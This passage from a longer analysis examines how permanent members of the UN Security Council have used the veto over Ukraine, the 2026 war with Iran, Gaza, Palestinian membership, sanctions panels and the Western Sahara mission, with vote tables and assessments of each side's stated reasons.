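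The risk of war between great powers, which Senator Connally cited in 1945, is still a strong reason to stop the Council from ordering military action against nuclear-armed Russia. It is a much weaker defence of these four vetoes, because none of the drafts authorised force or imposed sanctions. Russia used the vetoes to protect itself from an adverse judgment by the Council and, in the MH17 case, from a court.

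### Why the duty to abstain did not stop Russia

In the UN's first years, states that were parties to a dispute abstained when the Charter required it. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), the UN's record of practice lists eight such cases between 1946 and 1951: four by India, three by Britain and one by Egypt. The legal scholar Enrico Milano counted 16 breaches of the requirement between 1952 and 1990. The last state to comply was Argentina, which did not take part in the vote on its complaint that Israel had abducted the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory.

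Russia was free to vote on the MH17 tribunal because that draft invoked Chapter VII, which the duty to abstain does not cover. Its right to vote on the Crimea draft was much weaker. The February 2022 draft was harder to classify. Its sponsors had strengthened the case that Russia must abstain by removing the reference to Chapter VII, but they were still ordering Russia to withdraw, which looks more like enforcement than mediation.

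After that vote, Norway told the Council that Russia should have abstained "in the spirit of the Charter", a cautious phrase for a duty that the Charter states outright. The Council still counted Russia's vote. To exclude it, members would have had to decide whether an accused state can veto the finding that a dispute exists, a question they had avoided in 1946.

More governments have raised the duty since then, including Ecuador and Sierra Leone while they served on the Council. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad statement of aims for the UN, which calls for adherence to the clause. Security Council Report counted nine speakers from outside the Council who asked for the same at a Council debate in November 2025, one of them on behalf of 27 states, but no Council member did.

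The scholar Akira Kato concludes from protests of this kind that disuse has not ended the obligation to abstain. One proposal is for sponsors to cite Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, in a draft resolution, so that a party to the dispute cannot claim that the draft concerns enforcement. The draft could then not include enforcement measures, and someone would still have to rule that the party's vote did not count.

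### Taking the war to the General Assembly

Ukraine's supporters had a more practical route under the General Assembly's Uniting for Peace resolution. The Assembly adopted it on 3 November 1950, after the Soviet Union had ended its boycott of the Council and begun vetoing drafts on the Korean War. When disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting, the resolution lets the Assembly recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If the Assembly is not in session, nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency special session within 24 hours. Permanent members can't veto the Council's call for a session because the vote is procedural. The Assembly then needs a two-thirds majority of members present and voting to make a recommendation.

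The first session called in this way also dealt with permanent members at war. In October 1956 Britain and France vetoed drafts calling for a halt to Israel's invasion of Egypt, which they were about to join. The Council then voted seven to two, with Britain and France opposed, to summon the Assembly. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force, and British and French troops left before the end of the year. American financial pressure on Britain probably did more to bring about the withdrawal than the Assembly's votes. In 1980 the Assembly deplored the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan by 104 votes to 18, but nobody had comparable leverage over Moscow, and Soviet troops stayed for nine more years.

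On 27 February 2022, two days after Russia vetoed the draft resolution on its invasion, the United States and Albania proposed an emergency session on Ukraine. The Council approved it with the same 11 votes the draft had received. Russia voted against the session but could not veto it. The Council had last called such a session in 1982.

On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to deplore Russia's aggression and demand that its forces withdraw. Only Belarus, North Korea, Eritrea and Syria joined Russia in voting against, which made it hard for Russia to claim broad support. In October the Assembly rejected the annexations by 143 to 5, again with 35 abstentions. China and India abstained both times.

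Support was much lower for texts with practical consequences. In April 2022 the Assembly suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. The suspension took immediate effect because the Assembly elects the Human Rights Council's members and can suspend them. Some of the states that abstained said the decision was premature while investigations were continuing, so the lower vote count doesn't necessarily mean sympathy for Ukraine had fallen.

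In November 2022 the Assembly recommended a register of the damage caused by Russia's war, by 94 votes to 14, with 73 abstentions. Six months later the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, created the register in The Hague. The register can record claims but cannot pay them. In June 2025 the Council of Europe agreed with Ukraine to set up a special tribunal for the crime of aggression. The International Criminal Court can prosecute war crimes committed in Ukraine because Ukraine accepted its jurisdiction. But it cannot prosecute Russians for aggression unless the Security Council refers the matter, and Russia could veto a referral.

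These results are substantial for a body whose powers are mostly limited to making recommendations. But the Assembly could not make Russia withdraw or oblige any state to impose sanctions. Western governments adopted sanctions under their own laws, and the EU did so with the unanimous consent of its members. The Assembly has used Uniting for Peace to recommend force only once, in 1951, when it asked states to assist the UN action in Korea, and scholars disagree on whether that added anything to what the Council had already decided.

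### A debate after every veto

On 26 April 2022 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, the rule that it must debate every veto unless an emergency special session is already dealing with the situation. Liechtenstein had led work on the idea since before the pandemic, and the deadlock over Ukraine gave it new momentum. The 83 sponsors included France, Britain and the United States. The rule was unlikely to inconvenience France and Britain, which had long since stopped casting vetoes. Security Council Report suggests that the United States had less to lose than one might expect, because many of its vetoes concern Israel and the Palestinians, which the Assembly already discussed often in emergency session.

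When the General Assembly debates a veto, the state that cast it goes to the top of the list of speakers. It does not have to explain itself, but every such state has chosen to speak. The Assembly had held 13 of these debates by the end of 2025, on subjects from Mali to North Korea, so governments now regularly defend their vetoes before all UN members.

There is little evidence that the rule has made permanent members cast fewer vetoes. They blocked seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986 and nearly twice the average for the decade from 2015. This does not prove that the rule failed, because the wars in Gaza and Ukraine produced more drafts that a permanent member wanted to block. The rule may even encourage sponsors to force a vote they expect to lose, because a public debate will follow. Russia complained to the Assembly in July 2022 that many vetoes result from tactical attempts to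 make an opponent look bad.

Denmark was more hopeful in the same debate, suggesting that pressure from the elected members had helped the Council agree on aid to Syria after Russia's veto earlier that month. But the Council had reached its compromise before the Assembly met, so the debate could not have produced it. The rule also applies only to vetoes actually cast, so a permanent member that gets a draft withdrawn by threatening to veto it does not have to face a debate.

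### One text under two voting rules

On 24 February 2025, the third anniversary of the invasion, the United States put nearly the same short text to the Assembly and the Council. President Trump's new administration wanted a quick settlement with Russia, and in the text it mourned the loss of life and urged an end to "the conflict" without saying who had started it. European governments proposed amendments in both bodies.

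A majority in the General Assembly amended a US resolution to include references to Russia's full-scale invasion and Ukraine's territorial integrity. The United States then abstained on its own resolution, which passed by 93 votes to 8, with 73 abstentions. It had also voted with Russia against a separate Ukrainian and European resolution, which passed by 93 to 18.

In the Council, Russia vetoed two European amendments to the American draft. According to Security Council Report, one would have reaffirmed Ukraine's sovereignty and territorial integrity, and the other would have called for a just and lasting peace in line with the Charter. The Council then adopted the draft as resolution 2774 with ten votes in favour, including Russia's. The five European members abstained, including France and Britain, which considered the text badly incomplete and could have vetoed it.

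Resolution 2774 was the Council's first substantive resolution on the war since the full-scale invasion. The same governments voted on similar amendments on the same day, and the veto determined whether those amendments passed. The practical effect was small, because neither text put any pressure on Russia to stop fighting. A year later, the Council was discussing new Russian strikes on Ukraine. But Russia had kept any statement that it was the invader out of the only resolution with the Council's authority.

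### The Council's votes on the war with Iran

The American and Israeli attack on 28 February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and struck its nuclear sites, missiles and navy. Iran retaliated against Israel and against countries in the region that hosted American bases. It also attacked ships and disrupted traffic in the Strait of Hormuz, which about a fifth of the world's oil passes through. The Council voted as follows on the war and on related sanctions business:

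| Date | Proposal | For–against–abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Mar 2026 | Condemn Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan | 13–0–2 | Adopted as resolution 2817 |
| 11 Mar 2026 | Russian draft urging all parties to stop fighting | 4–2–9 | Too few votes |
| 12 Mar 2026 | Agenda for a meeting on Iran sanctions | 11–2–2 | Adopted; procedural, so no veto |
| 7 Apr 2026 | Encourage states to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz | 11–2–2 | Vetoed by Russia and China |
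| 17 Sep 2026 | Extend the panel monitoring Iran sanctions | 11–2–2 | Vetoed by Russia and China |

Bahrain wrote the first draft for the Gulf monarchies and Jordan. The draft condemned Iran's strikes on those countries and its threats to shipping, but did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. Security Council Report's *The Middle East Crisis* (2026) reports that Russia and China called the text unbalanced, and that Bahrain softened it only slightly. Russia and China still abstained rather than veto it. China said it shared the Gulf states' concerns, according to Mishra's *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails* (2026). Because 136 states co-sponsored the text and both governments value their ties with the Gulf, a veto would also have hurt them diplomatically.

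Russia's rival draft named no country. It mourned the dead, urged all parties to stop fighting and called for a return to negotiations. Russia, China, Pakistan and Somalia voted for it, the United States and Latvia voted against, and nine members abstained, including Britain and France. Dawn and the Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Security Council Resolution Urging Halt to Middle East Hostilities* (2026) wrongly reported that the United States had vetoed the draft. It received only four of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even if the United States had abstained. Security Council Report's *Status Update since our March Forecast* (2026) gives the lack of nine votes as the reason it failed.

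The United States benefited from that distinction because it defeated a call for a ceasefire in its own war without having to cast a veto. Some members had their own reasons not to support Russia. Latvia said it agreed with the values in the text but did not believe that a state violating them daily in Ukraine had proposed it in good faith. Others thought the Council should focus on the draft from the countries under Iranian attack. Yeni Şafak's *UN Security Council fails to pass Russian resolution on Middle East* (2026) reported that Nebenzia, still Russia's ambassador, called the result "a disgrace".

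The next day Russia tried to stop a meeting on the committee that oversees sanctions on Iran. The United States, which held the Council presidency that month, put the agenda to a vote. Eleven members approved it. Russia and China voted against it, but permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions. The United States then used the meeting to argue its case for the war, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *US and allies clash with Russia and China over Iran nuclear programme* (2026). Four years earlier, Russia had chaired the vote on its own invasion of Ukraine. Neither country broke the Council's rules as president.

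### The veto on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz

The first clear veto over the war came on 7 April, after more than two weeks of negotiation that greatly weakened the original draft. Bahrain's first version, circulated on 21 March, invoked Chapter VII and authorised states to use "all necessary means", which includes military action, to keep the strait open. Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) describes the changes. Bahrain first removed the reference to Chapter VII but kept the authorisation. Russia, China and France objected, and France wanted any use of force to be strictly defensive. Bahrain then offered "all defensive means necessary", and finally dropped the authorisation. The text put to a vote demanded that Iran stop attacking merchant ships, but only encouraged states to coordinate defensive efforts such as escorting them.

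Russia and China vetoed the resolution anyway. Newsmax's *Russia, China Veto UN Hormuz Resolution* (2026) reported Nebenzia as saying it would have given the United States and Israel "carte blanche for continued aggression". Hours earlier, Trump had threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran reopened the strait and made a deal. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, cited the threat as a reason not to adopt language that others could misuse.

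Russia had made a similar argument about Libya when it vetoed drafts on Syria, but the facts supported the argument better here. The United States was already bombing Iran and threatening to do much more, and the draft still declared Iran's actions a threat to international peace. Russia and China had also let a harsh condemnation of Iran pass in March, which suggests that they cared more about possible military use of the April text than about shielding Iran from criticism. However, the final draft authorised no force and required any escorts to respect international law. The Gulf states, which had not launched the war, lost the Council's backing for protecting their trade.

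Little else depended on the vote. Newsmax doubted that the resolution would have affected the war even if adopted, because its sponsors had weakened it so much. Britain had already brought 40 countries together to discuss a coalition to reopen the strait. The veto did not restrain the United States, which had not asked for the Council's permission to attack.

In May the United States and Bahrain circulated another draft, which demanded that Iran stop attacks and mining in the strait and disclose where it had laid mines. The Indian Express' *US pushes new UN action on Iran, China-Russia veto threat looms* reported that diplomats expected Russia and China to veto it. China again objected to the use of Chapter VII. Russia's mission to the UN said that Russia and China had blocked the draft and proposed one of their own, but Mail.ru's *Россия и КНР заблокировали резолюцию Совбеза ООН по Ирану*,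 which reported the statement, gave no vote count. If the sponsors gave up because they expected to lose, the draft was in effect vetoed without a recorded vote.

The September veto blocked an attempt to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*).

### How the Council treated Russia and the United States

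Both governments said they were removing a threat. Russia claimed to be defending the people of Donbas and itself. The United States told the Council on 28 February 2026 that Iran's nuclear and missile programmes threatened international peace and that it intended to destroy them. Neither had the Council's authorisation, without which the Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack. Some lawyers extend this to an imminent attack, but destroying weapons programmes because they may become dangerous later is hard to fit within either version. Russia's conduct was worse because it also annexed territory, which the United States did not try to do in Iran, but this difference does not make the American attack lawful.

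The Council treated the two wars very differently. Eleven members voted to deplore Russia's aggression by name, and the Council then sent the matter to the General Assembly. In the Iran war, the Council condemned only Iran's retaliation against its neighbours. None of the drafts it voted on in March and April 2026 condemned the American and Israeli strikes. Even Russia's draft did not mention them, perhaps because a milder text was more likely to win support.

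Iran's attacks on seven states that had not formally joined the war partly explain the difference. Those states had a legitimate complaint, whatever had provoked Iran. A government could condemn the attacks and also want the whole war to stop, as Pakistan and Somalia showed by voting for both drafts on 11 March. Still, the nine members that abstained on the Russian draft could have supported its call for a ceasefire too. Their distrust of Russia was understandable, but they could have proposed the same text under another sponsor.

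Few of the major powers were consistent. China called the strikes on Iran a "clear violation" of the Charter, according to Mint's *China Vetoes UN Security Council Draft Resolution On Strait Of Hormuz*, but it had abstained on every Council draft that condemned Russia's actions in Ukraine. Russia demanded respect for Iran's sovereignty while occupying parts of Ukraine. The United States led the effort to condemn the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 but voted against an Assembly resolution condemning it in 2025. Britain and France defended Ukraine's territorial integrity but abstained on a call to stop the war with Iran.

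The Russian draft of March 2026 called for negotiations to settle a conflict in which the United States was fighting. If Russia had a duty to abstain on Crimea, there is a good case that the United States had a duty to abstain on this draft. The US vote did not change the result, but a stronger draft might have reached nine votes, and the United States has vetoed criticism of its own wars before. In December 1989 it joined Britain and France in vetoing a draft that condemned its invasion of Panama.

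An emergency special session could also have considered the attack on Iran, since a permanent member cannot veto the decision to call one. Calling it would have required the support of nine Council members or a majority of UN members. Eleven Council members supported Ukraine in 2022, while four supported the only ceasefire text put to the Council in March 2026.

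## Gaza: repeated vetoes by the United States, 2023 to 2025

The United States used its veto over Gaza to protect an ally, as Russia had done over Syria. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked Israel, killing almost 1,200 people and taking about 240 hostages. Israel responded by bombing, blockading and invading Gaza. From October 2023 to September 2025 the United States vetoed six draft resolutions on the war:

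| Date | Main demand | For–against–abstaining | Stated American reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Oct 2023 | Humanitarian pauses in the fighting | 12–1–2 | No mention of Israel's right to self-defence; diplomacy needed time |
| 8 Dec 2023 | Immediate humanitarian ceasefire | 13–1–1 | No condemnation of Hamas, which would stay in place |
| 20 Feb 2024 | Immediate humanitarian ceasefire | 13–1–1 | Would endanger talks on freeing the hostages |
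| 20 Nov 2024 | Immediate, unconditional and permanent ceasefire | 14–1–0 | Ceasefire did not depend on the hostages' release |
| 4 Jun 2025 | Permanent ceasefire and an end to limits on aid | 14–1–0 | Would leave Hamas able to attack again |
| 18 Sep 2025 | Permanent ceasefire and an end to limits on aid | 14–1–0 | Would leave Hamas in power and able to regroup |

No other member voted against any of these drafts. Britain abstained on the first three and voted for the last three, which all ten elected members had sponsored together.

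An earlier Russian draft calling for a ceasefire failed without a veto on 16 October 2023, with five votes in favour, four against and six abstentions, according to UN News' *UPDATING LIVE* (2023).

### The American case and the replies

The United States complained repeatedly that the drafts left out Hamas's responsibility for the war. In December 2023 its representative, Robert Wood, asked why the sponsors had declined to condemn the October attack (UN, 2023). Many members shared the complaint. Britain abstained partly for this reason. In February 2024 France called the Council's silence on the attack incomprehensible but still voted for the draft.

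But the omission can't explain all the vetoes. The UN summary of the October 2023 meeting shows that Brazil's draft did condemn the Hamas attacks, and the United States vetoed it anyway. In March 2024 the United States let a text pass that did not condemn them. Later sponsors could have tested American good faith by including a condemnation, but Brazil's experience gave them little reason to expect it to win American support.

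The other main American argument concerned the negotiations that the United States was mediating between Israel and Hamas with Egypt and Qatar. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said that demanding an unconditional ceasefire could prolong both the fighting and the hostages' captivity (JURIST's *US vetoes UN Security Council Gaza ceasefire resolution* (2024)). All six drafts called for the hostages' release, but none made a ceasefire depend on it. The hostages were Hamas's main bargaining asset, and Hamas would have less reason to release them if the Council made Israel stop fighting whether or not they were freed.

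China replied in November 2024 that setting a precondition for a ceasefire gave a green light to continuing the war, according to the UN summary of the meeting. Russia had complained that February that the United States asked for more time for diplomacy with each veto while the death toll rose.

Events partly support the American view. Mediators arranged the truces of November 2023, January 2025 and October 2025, and most of the hostages who came home alive were freed under those deals. But the truces do not show that a Council demand for a ceasefire would have wrecked the talks. When the Council did demand one in March 2024, the Israeli prime minister's office blamed the resolution for Hamas's rejection of a proposed deal. The US State Department disagreed, saying Hamas had prepared its answer before the vote.

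By 2025 the United States objected to any permanent ceasefire that left Hamas in power, even if it freed the hostages. France also wanted Hamas disarmed and kept out of government, according to the UN (2025), but it voted for the September draft resolution. Introducing the draft, Denmark said that experts had confirmed famine in Gaza.

The American case was weakest on aid. The reasons for opposing a permanent ceasefire did not justify restricting food for civilians, and France had said in June that aid should not depend on a ceasefire. The United States replied that Hamas profited from aid deliveries, but that was a reason to ask for safeguards, which the Council included in a resolution that November.

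The United States also accused the sponsors of provoking its vetoes. According to the UN (2025), it called the draft in June 2025 a performance designed to provoke a veto, and Slovenia denied this. The charge is hard to test, because a sponsor can want a text to pass and also want its opponent to face public criticism for blocking it.

### What the Council adopted

The Council adopted five main resolutions on the war between November 2023 and November 2025:

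| Date | Resolution | Main content | Votes in favour | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Nov 2023 | 2712 | Call for humanitarian pauses | 12 | United States, Britain, Russia |
| 22 Dec 2023 | 2720 | Create a UN post to coordinate aid | 13 | United States, Russia |
| 25 Mar 2024 | 2728 | Demand a ceasefire for Ramadan | 14 | United States |
| 10 Jun 2024 | 2735 | Support an American ceasefire plan | 14 | Russia |
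| 17 Nov 2025 | 2803 | Endorse President Trump's plan and authorise a force | 13 | Russia, China |

Resolution 2712 called for the same kind of pauses as the draft that the United States had vetoed four weeks earlier. This time the United States abstained, even though the resolution neither condemned Hamas nor mentioned Israel's right to self-defence, so the US position had changed more than the wording.

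The United States had more influence over the text of resolution 2720. After days of negotiation, the sponsors replaced a call to suspend the fighting with a call to create the conditions for a lasting end to it. Russia proposed an amendment to restore the stronger wording. Ten members voted for it, but the United States vetoed it and then abstained on the weaker text. The usual count of six vetoes does not include the veto of this amendment.

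The United States also drafted its own resolutions, but having a veto did not help it get them adopted. Russia and China vetoed an American draft in October 2023. In February 2024 the United States circulated another, which Al-Monitor (2024) described as the first American text on the war to use the word "ceasefire", though it did not call for an immediate one. The version put to a vote on 22 March referred to the "imperative" of an immediate and sustained ceasefire. Russia and China vetoed it as well. Eleven members voted in favour, Algeria also voted against, and Guyana abstained.

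Russia objected that the text did not demand a ceasefire, and China called for an unconditional one. Algeria said that the text's references to limiting harm to civilians during military operations implied permission to continue them. UN News' *Russia and China veto US resolution* (2024) confirms that the text stated a need for a ceasefire without ordering one. Still, its weakness was a poor reason to veto it, because Russia and China could have abstained and then supported the stronger draft that the elected members were already circulating. Their veto also blocked what would have been the Council's first condemnation of the October attack. But if the American text had passed, the United States could have claimed that a second resolution was unnecessary.

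Three days later the Council adopted the elected members' draft as resolution 2728, with the United States abstaining. The resolution demanded an immediate ceasefire for Ramadan, which had about two weeks left, and the unconditional release of all hostages. Shortly before the vote, the sponsors replaced the word "permanent" with "lasting". According to UN News' *Gaza* (2024), Russia tried to restore the original word but did not get enough votes.

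China claimed to have forced the United States to stop obstructing the Council. Repeated votes probably added to the pressure, but so did growing hunger in Gaza and criticism of President Biden at home.

In June 2024 the Security Council adopted a resolution on the war proposed by the United States for the first time. Resolution 2735 supported a plan that Biden had announced ten days earlier. The plan would begin with a temporary truce and the release of some hostages, and lead to a permanent end to the fighting. The resolution said that Israel had accepted the plan and called on Hamas to do so. Russia abstained, questioning whether Israel had agreed.

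Trump's plan came closer to the terms the United States had insisted on. In June 2025 CP24's *US vetoes UN Security Council resolution demanding an immediate Gaza ceasefire* (2025) listed the American demands as condemning the October attack, linking a ceasefire to the hostages' release, and requiring Hamas to disarm and leave Gaza. The plan required Hamas to free the hostages, disarm and give up any role in government, but allowed members who gave up their weapons to stay. That November, Resolution 2803 endorsed the plan, backed a Board of Peace chaired by Trump to oversee Gaza's interim administration, and authorised an International Stabilization Force. Israel would withdraw in stages linked to disarmament, but could keep troops along a security perimeter.

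Several members disliked how the United States had handled the text. Pakistan said the text left out important suggestions from several delegations, including a clear path to Palestinian statehood, according to the UN (2025). China complained of rushed consultations. The American representative warned that a vote against the resolution was a vote to return to war. Russia had prepared a competing draft, according to China Daily (2025), but abstained along with China. Arab and Muslim governments had endorsed the American text, so a veto would have put Russia and China at odds with states whose support they wanted.

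The United States could wait for terms it accepted, because without a ceasefire resolution the war continued, and that suited Israel better than it suited the states trying to end the war. Getting its own text adopted was harder, because it needed the other members' cooperation. American influence over Israel was also important. The United States had brokered the ceasefire of 10 October 2025 before the Council voted on resolution 2803, and other members had good reason not to put the truce at risk.

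### Palestinian membership

On 18 April 2024 the United States vetoed a draft recommending that the General Assembly admit the State of Palestine to the UN. Twelve members voted in favour, and Britain and Switzerland abstained. The Assembly can admit a new member only if the Council recommends it.

The United States said it supported a Palestinian state but that statehood should come from direct negotiations with Israel. It also questioned whether Palestine met the requirements for membership while Hamas controlled Gaza. Supporters of membership replied that requiring negotiations gave Israel an effective veto over it, since Israel could refuse to negotiate. Their argument is strong, because admission would not have settled borders, security or the other subjects of negotiation. The United States also had a domestic reason to oppose membership, since American law restricts funding for UN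 bodies that give the Palestinians the standing of a member state.

In May the Assembly declared by 143 votes to 9, with 25 abstentions, that Palestine qualified for membership. It gave the Palestinian delegation new rights, such as submitting proposals, but could not give it a vote.

### Whether ceasefire demands were obeyed

Neither side complied with resolution 2728. Israel kept fighting through Ramadan and sent ground forces into the southern city of Rafah in May 2024. Hamas did not release the remaining hostages. The Gaza health ministry, whose figures do not separate civilians from fighters, had counted more than 32,000 deaths when the Council voted and more than 34,000 by early May.

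The United States weakened Resolution 2728 by calling it non-binding, which other members disputed. The International Court of Justice held in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia that a Council decision can be binding without invoking Chapter VII, depending on its wording and context. The resolution used the word "demands", which supports the view that it was binding. But penalties would have required a further Council decision, which the United States could have vetoed.

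Israel responded more quickly to direct American pressure. On 1 April 2024 Israeli strikes killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen. Three days later Biden told Prime Minister Netanyahu that American policy would depend on what Israel did to protect civilians and aid workers. Within hours Israel announced it would open another crossing and a port for aid.

Resolution 2735 had a better result, but only seven months after the vote. In January 2025, Israel and Hamas agreed to a truce along the lines of the resolution's plan. Israel resumed large-scale attacks in March, before the two sides had agreed on the truce's second stage.

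Israel's own statements give little reason to think a further demand would have stopped it. In June 2025 its ambassador told the Council that no resolution or vote would stand in Israel's way. He had also said in November 2024, fairly, that Hamas had ignored four resolutions demanding the hostages' release.

A ceasefire demand that the United States allowed to pass by abstaining would therefore probably have changed little in Gaza. It might have given other governments a stronger legal reason to stop selling arms to Israel, but the United States was by far the largest supplier. Israel would have found it much harder to refuse if the United States had voted for a demand and threatened to withhold weapons, but the United States could have made that threat without the Council. The vetoes mattered partly because Israel could infer from them that no such threat was coming.

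### Resolution 2803 a year later

Israel and Hamas had carried out only part of the American plan by late 2026. Nickolay Mladenov, the Board of Peace's representative for Gaza, told the Council on 30 November that all the hostages had returned, major military operations had decreased and more aid was arriving (Arab News, *Collapse of Gaza ceasefire would leave no peace plan to return to*). But Israeli strikes continued every day, and local health authorities had counted 1,679 Palestinian deaths since the ceasefire began. About 1.36 million people were living in tents and makeshift shelters (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026).

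Each side blamed the other for the delays. Hamas and other Palestinian factions had agreed in July to give up their weapons, but the American ambassador said four months later that Hamas was still armed. Netanyahu accused Hamas of obstructing aid and defended Israel's continued operations against it, according to JNS's *Netanyahu reaffirms Israel's commitment to Board of Peace* (2026). The Board of Peace criticised both sides. Its November report faulted Israel for restricting supplies and keeping the new civilian administration out of Gaza, according to ETV Bharat's *Board Of Peace Delivers Bleak Report On Gaza* (2026).

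The stabilisation force had not deployed a year after the Council authorised it. Israel approved an initial deployment on 29 November 2026 and said the force's only mission was to disarm Hamas. JNS's *Board of Peace rep praises latest Gaza developments* reported that it was unclear whether the countries providing troops would disarm Hamas. When the Council voted, China complained that the resolution was vague about the force's structure and terms. The authorisation for the force and the Board of Peace ends on 31 December 2027, and Russia or China could veto an extension.

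## Sanctions and missions that lapse or return unless the Council agrees

The Security Council gives most peacekeeping missions an end date, as it did with the stabilisation force for Gaza, so a single veto of a renewal can end them. Russia had power over cross-border aid to Syria because the Council's authorisation for it also had an end date. Many UN sanctions have no end date, so any permanent member can keep them in place by vetoing a resolution to lift them. In 2015 the Council also decided that sanctions on Iran, once lifted, would return unless it voted to keep them lifted.

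These seven proposals all failed, with different results:

| Date | Proposal | For–against–abstaining | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Aug 2023 | Renew sanctions on Mali and the panel monitoring them | 13–1–1 | Sanctions and panel ended |
| 28 Mar 2024 | Renew the panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea | 13–1–1 | Panel ended, sanctions stayed |
| 19 Sep 2025 | Keep UN sanctions on Iran lifted | 4–9–2 | Sanctions returned |
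| 26 Sep 2025 | Delay the return of those sanctions by six months | 4–9–2 | Sanctions returned |
| 17 Sep 2026 | Renew the panel monitoring sanctions on Iran | 11–2–2 | Panel ended; members dispute whether the sanctions are in force |
| 30 Oct 2026 | American text to replace the Western Sahara mission | 11 in favour, vetoed by Russia | Mission ended, since the Russian text failed too |
| 30 Oct 2026 | Russian text to renew the Western Sahara mission | 3–1–11 | Mission ended |

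### The panel on North Korea

The Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since 2006 over its nuclear weapons and missiles. Russia and China voted for all of them, and none has an end date. In 2009 the Council added a panel of experts to investigate breaches, but it had to renew the panel's mandate every year. Russia could not lift the sanctions by itself, because the United States, Britain or France would have vetoed the attempt, but it could end the panel by vetoing the renewal. It did so in March 2024, while China abstained.

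Before the vote, Russia had also asked for an end date on the sanctions. This idea has some merit, because a target has less reason to comply if one hostile permanent member can keep sanctions in place indefinitely. But Russia had accepted the sanctions without an end date and was now using the panel's renewal to reopen them, which is linkage. It also had a more direct interest in closing the panel, which was examining North Korean arms shipments to Russia for the war in Ukraine. *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon 2026) says the panel's last report documented several Russian breaches of the sanctions.

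Russia had achieved more in Mali seven months earlier, when its veto ended both the sanctions there and their panel. The sanctions, on people accused of obstructing a peace agreement, needed yearly renewal, as did the panel. Mali's military government, which relied on Russian mercenaries, wanted the sanctions gone. The two outcomes differed because the Council had, years before, put an end date on one set of sanctions but not the other.

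In October 2024 eleven governments created the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the panel's work on North Korea outside the UN. The members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. The team published a report on North Korea's arms trade with Russia in May 2025 and another on its cryptocurrency thefts and overseas IT workers that October. No permanent member can close the team with a veto or hold up its reports the way Russia held up one of the panel's in 2018.

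But the team has no mandate from the Council. The Council had urged every state to give the UN panel information, whereas only the team's own members have promised to help it. The panel's mandate also let it recommend that the Council's sanctions committee penalise particular people or ships. The loss of neutrality probably matters more. The panel's eight experts included a Russian and a Chinese national, which made its findings harder to dismiss as Western claims. Every member of the new team is an ally or close partner of the United States. Its evidence may be as good as the panel's, but it will persuade fewer of the governments whose ports and banks the sanctions depend on.

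### The end of the mission in Western Sahara

Western Sahara is a former Spanish colony. Morocco claims it and controls about 80% of it, while the Polisario Front, backed by Algeria, seeks independence. In 1991 the Council created MINURSO, a mission to monitor a ceasefire and prepare a referendum on the territory's future. The referendum never took place because the two sides couldn't agree on who could vote. The observers stayed after the ceasefire collapsed in 2020.

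The Council last renewed the mission in October 2025. Eleven members voted in favour, three (Russia, China and Pakistan) abstained, and Algeria did not take part (United Nations, 2025). The resolution treated Morocco's offer of autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as a basis for negotiations.

A year later the United States wanted the Council to go much further. Its draft would have called such autonomy the only feasible solution, closed the peacekeeping mission on 30 April 2027 and created a political mission that would not prepare a referendum, according to Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. Eleven members voted for the draft, according to the Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026), but Russia vetoed it, saying that it sidelined the Sahrawi people's right to self-determination. Russia then proposed renewing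 the existing mandate for a year, and only three members voted for its text. An analysis carried by allAfrica describes the American vote against the Russian text as a second veto, but the text was six votes short and would have failed anyway.

The mandate ran out at midnight the next day. Russia's ambassador had called his vote "a life-saving veto, so to speak", according to Pan-African News Wire's *Western Sahara* (2026). The veto spared the Polisario a Council resolution that all but ruled out independence, and the Polisario thanked Russia for it. But it also meant the end of the mission, although the American draft would have closed it six months later. Russia blamed the members that had refused a simple renewal, with some justification. The eleven that abstained could have voted to keep the observers in place for another year without accepting anything new about the territory's future.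 They may have expected the United States to veto the renewal, but their abstentions meant it didn't have to.

Fear of the deadline pushed the other members towards Russia's terms in the disputes over aid to Syria, but over Western Sahara neither the United States nor Russia feared it enough to give way. Morocco feared it least, since it already held most of the territory and needed no resolution to stay there. According to *UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026), Morocco's foreign minister said that his country had known Russia would block the American text and saw this as a chance to "review certain rules of the game". The royal palace now wants the Council to drop the subject.

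The UN began closing the mission on 1 November. It had to send home about 160 military observers, release about 180 civilian staff and shut some 13 sites (Oubachir and Lederer's *UN's Peacekeeping Mission in Western Sahara Enters Liquidation Phase After Mandate Expires* (2026)). On 1 December it withdrew the last 30 observers from the five posts east of the long sand wall that divides the territory, leaving four posts in the west to close (Infobae's *La ONU retira a 30 observadores del Sáhara Occidental* (2026)). The UN's envoy, Staffan de Mistura, is still trying to bring the parties to an agreement.

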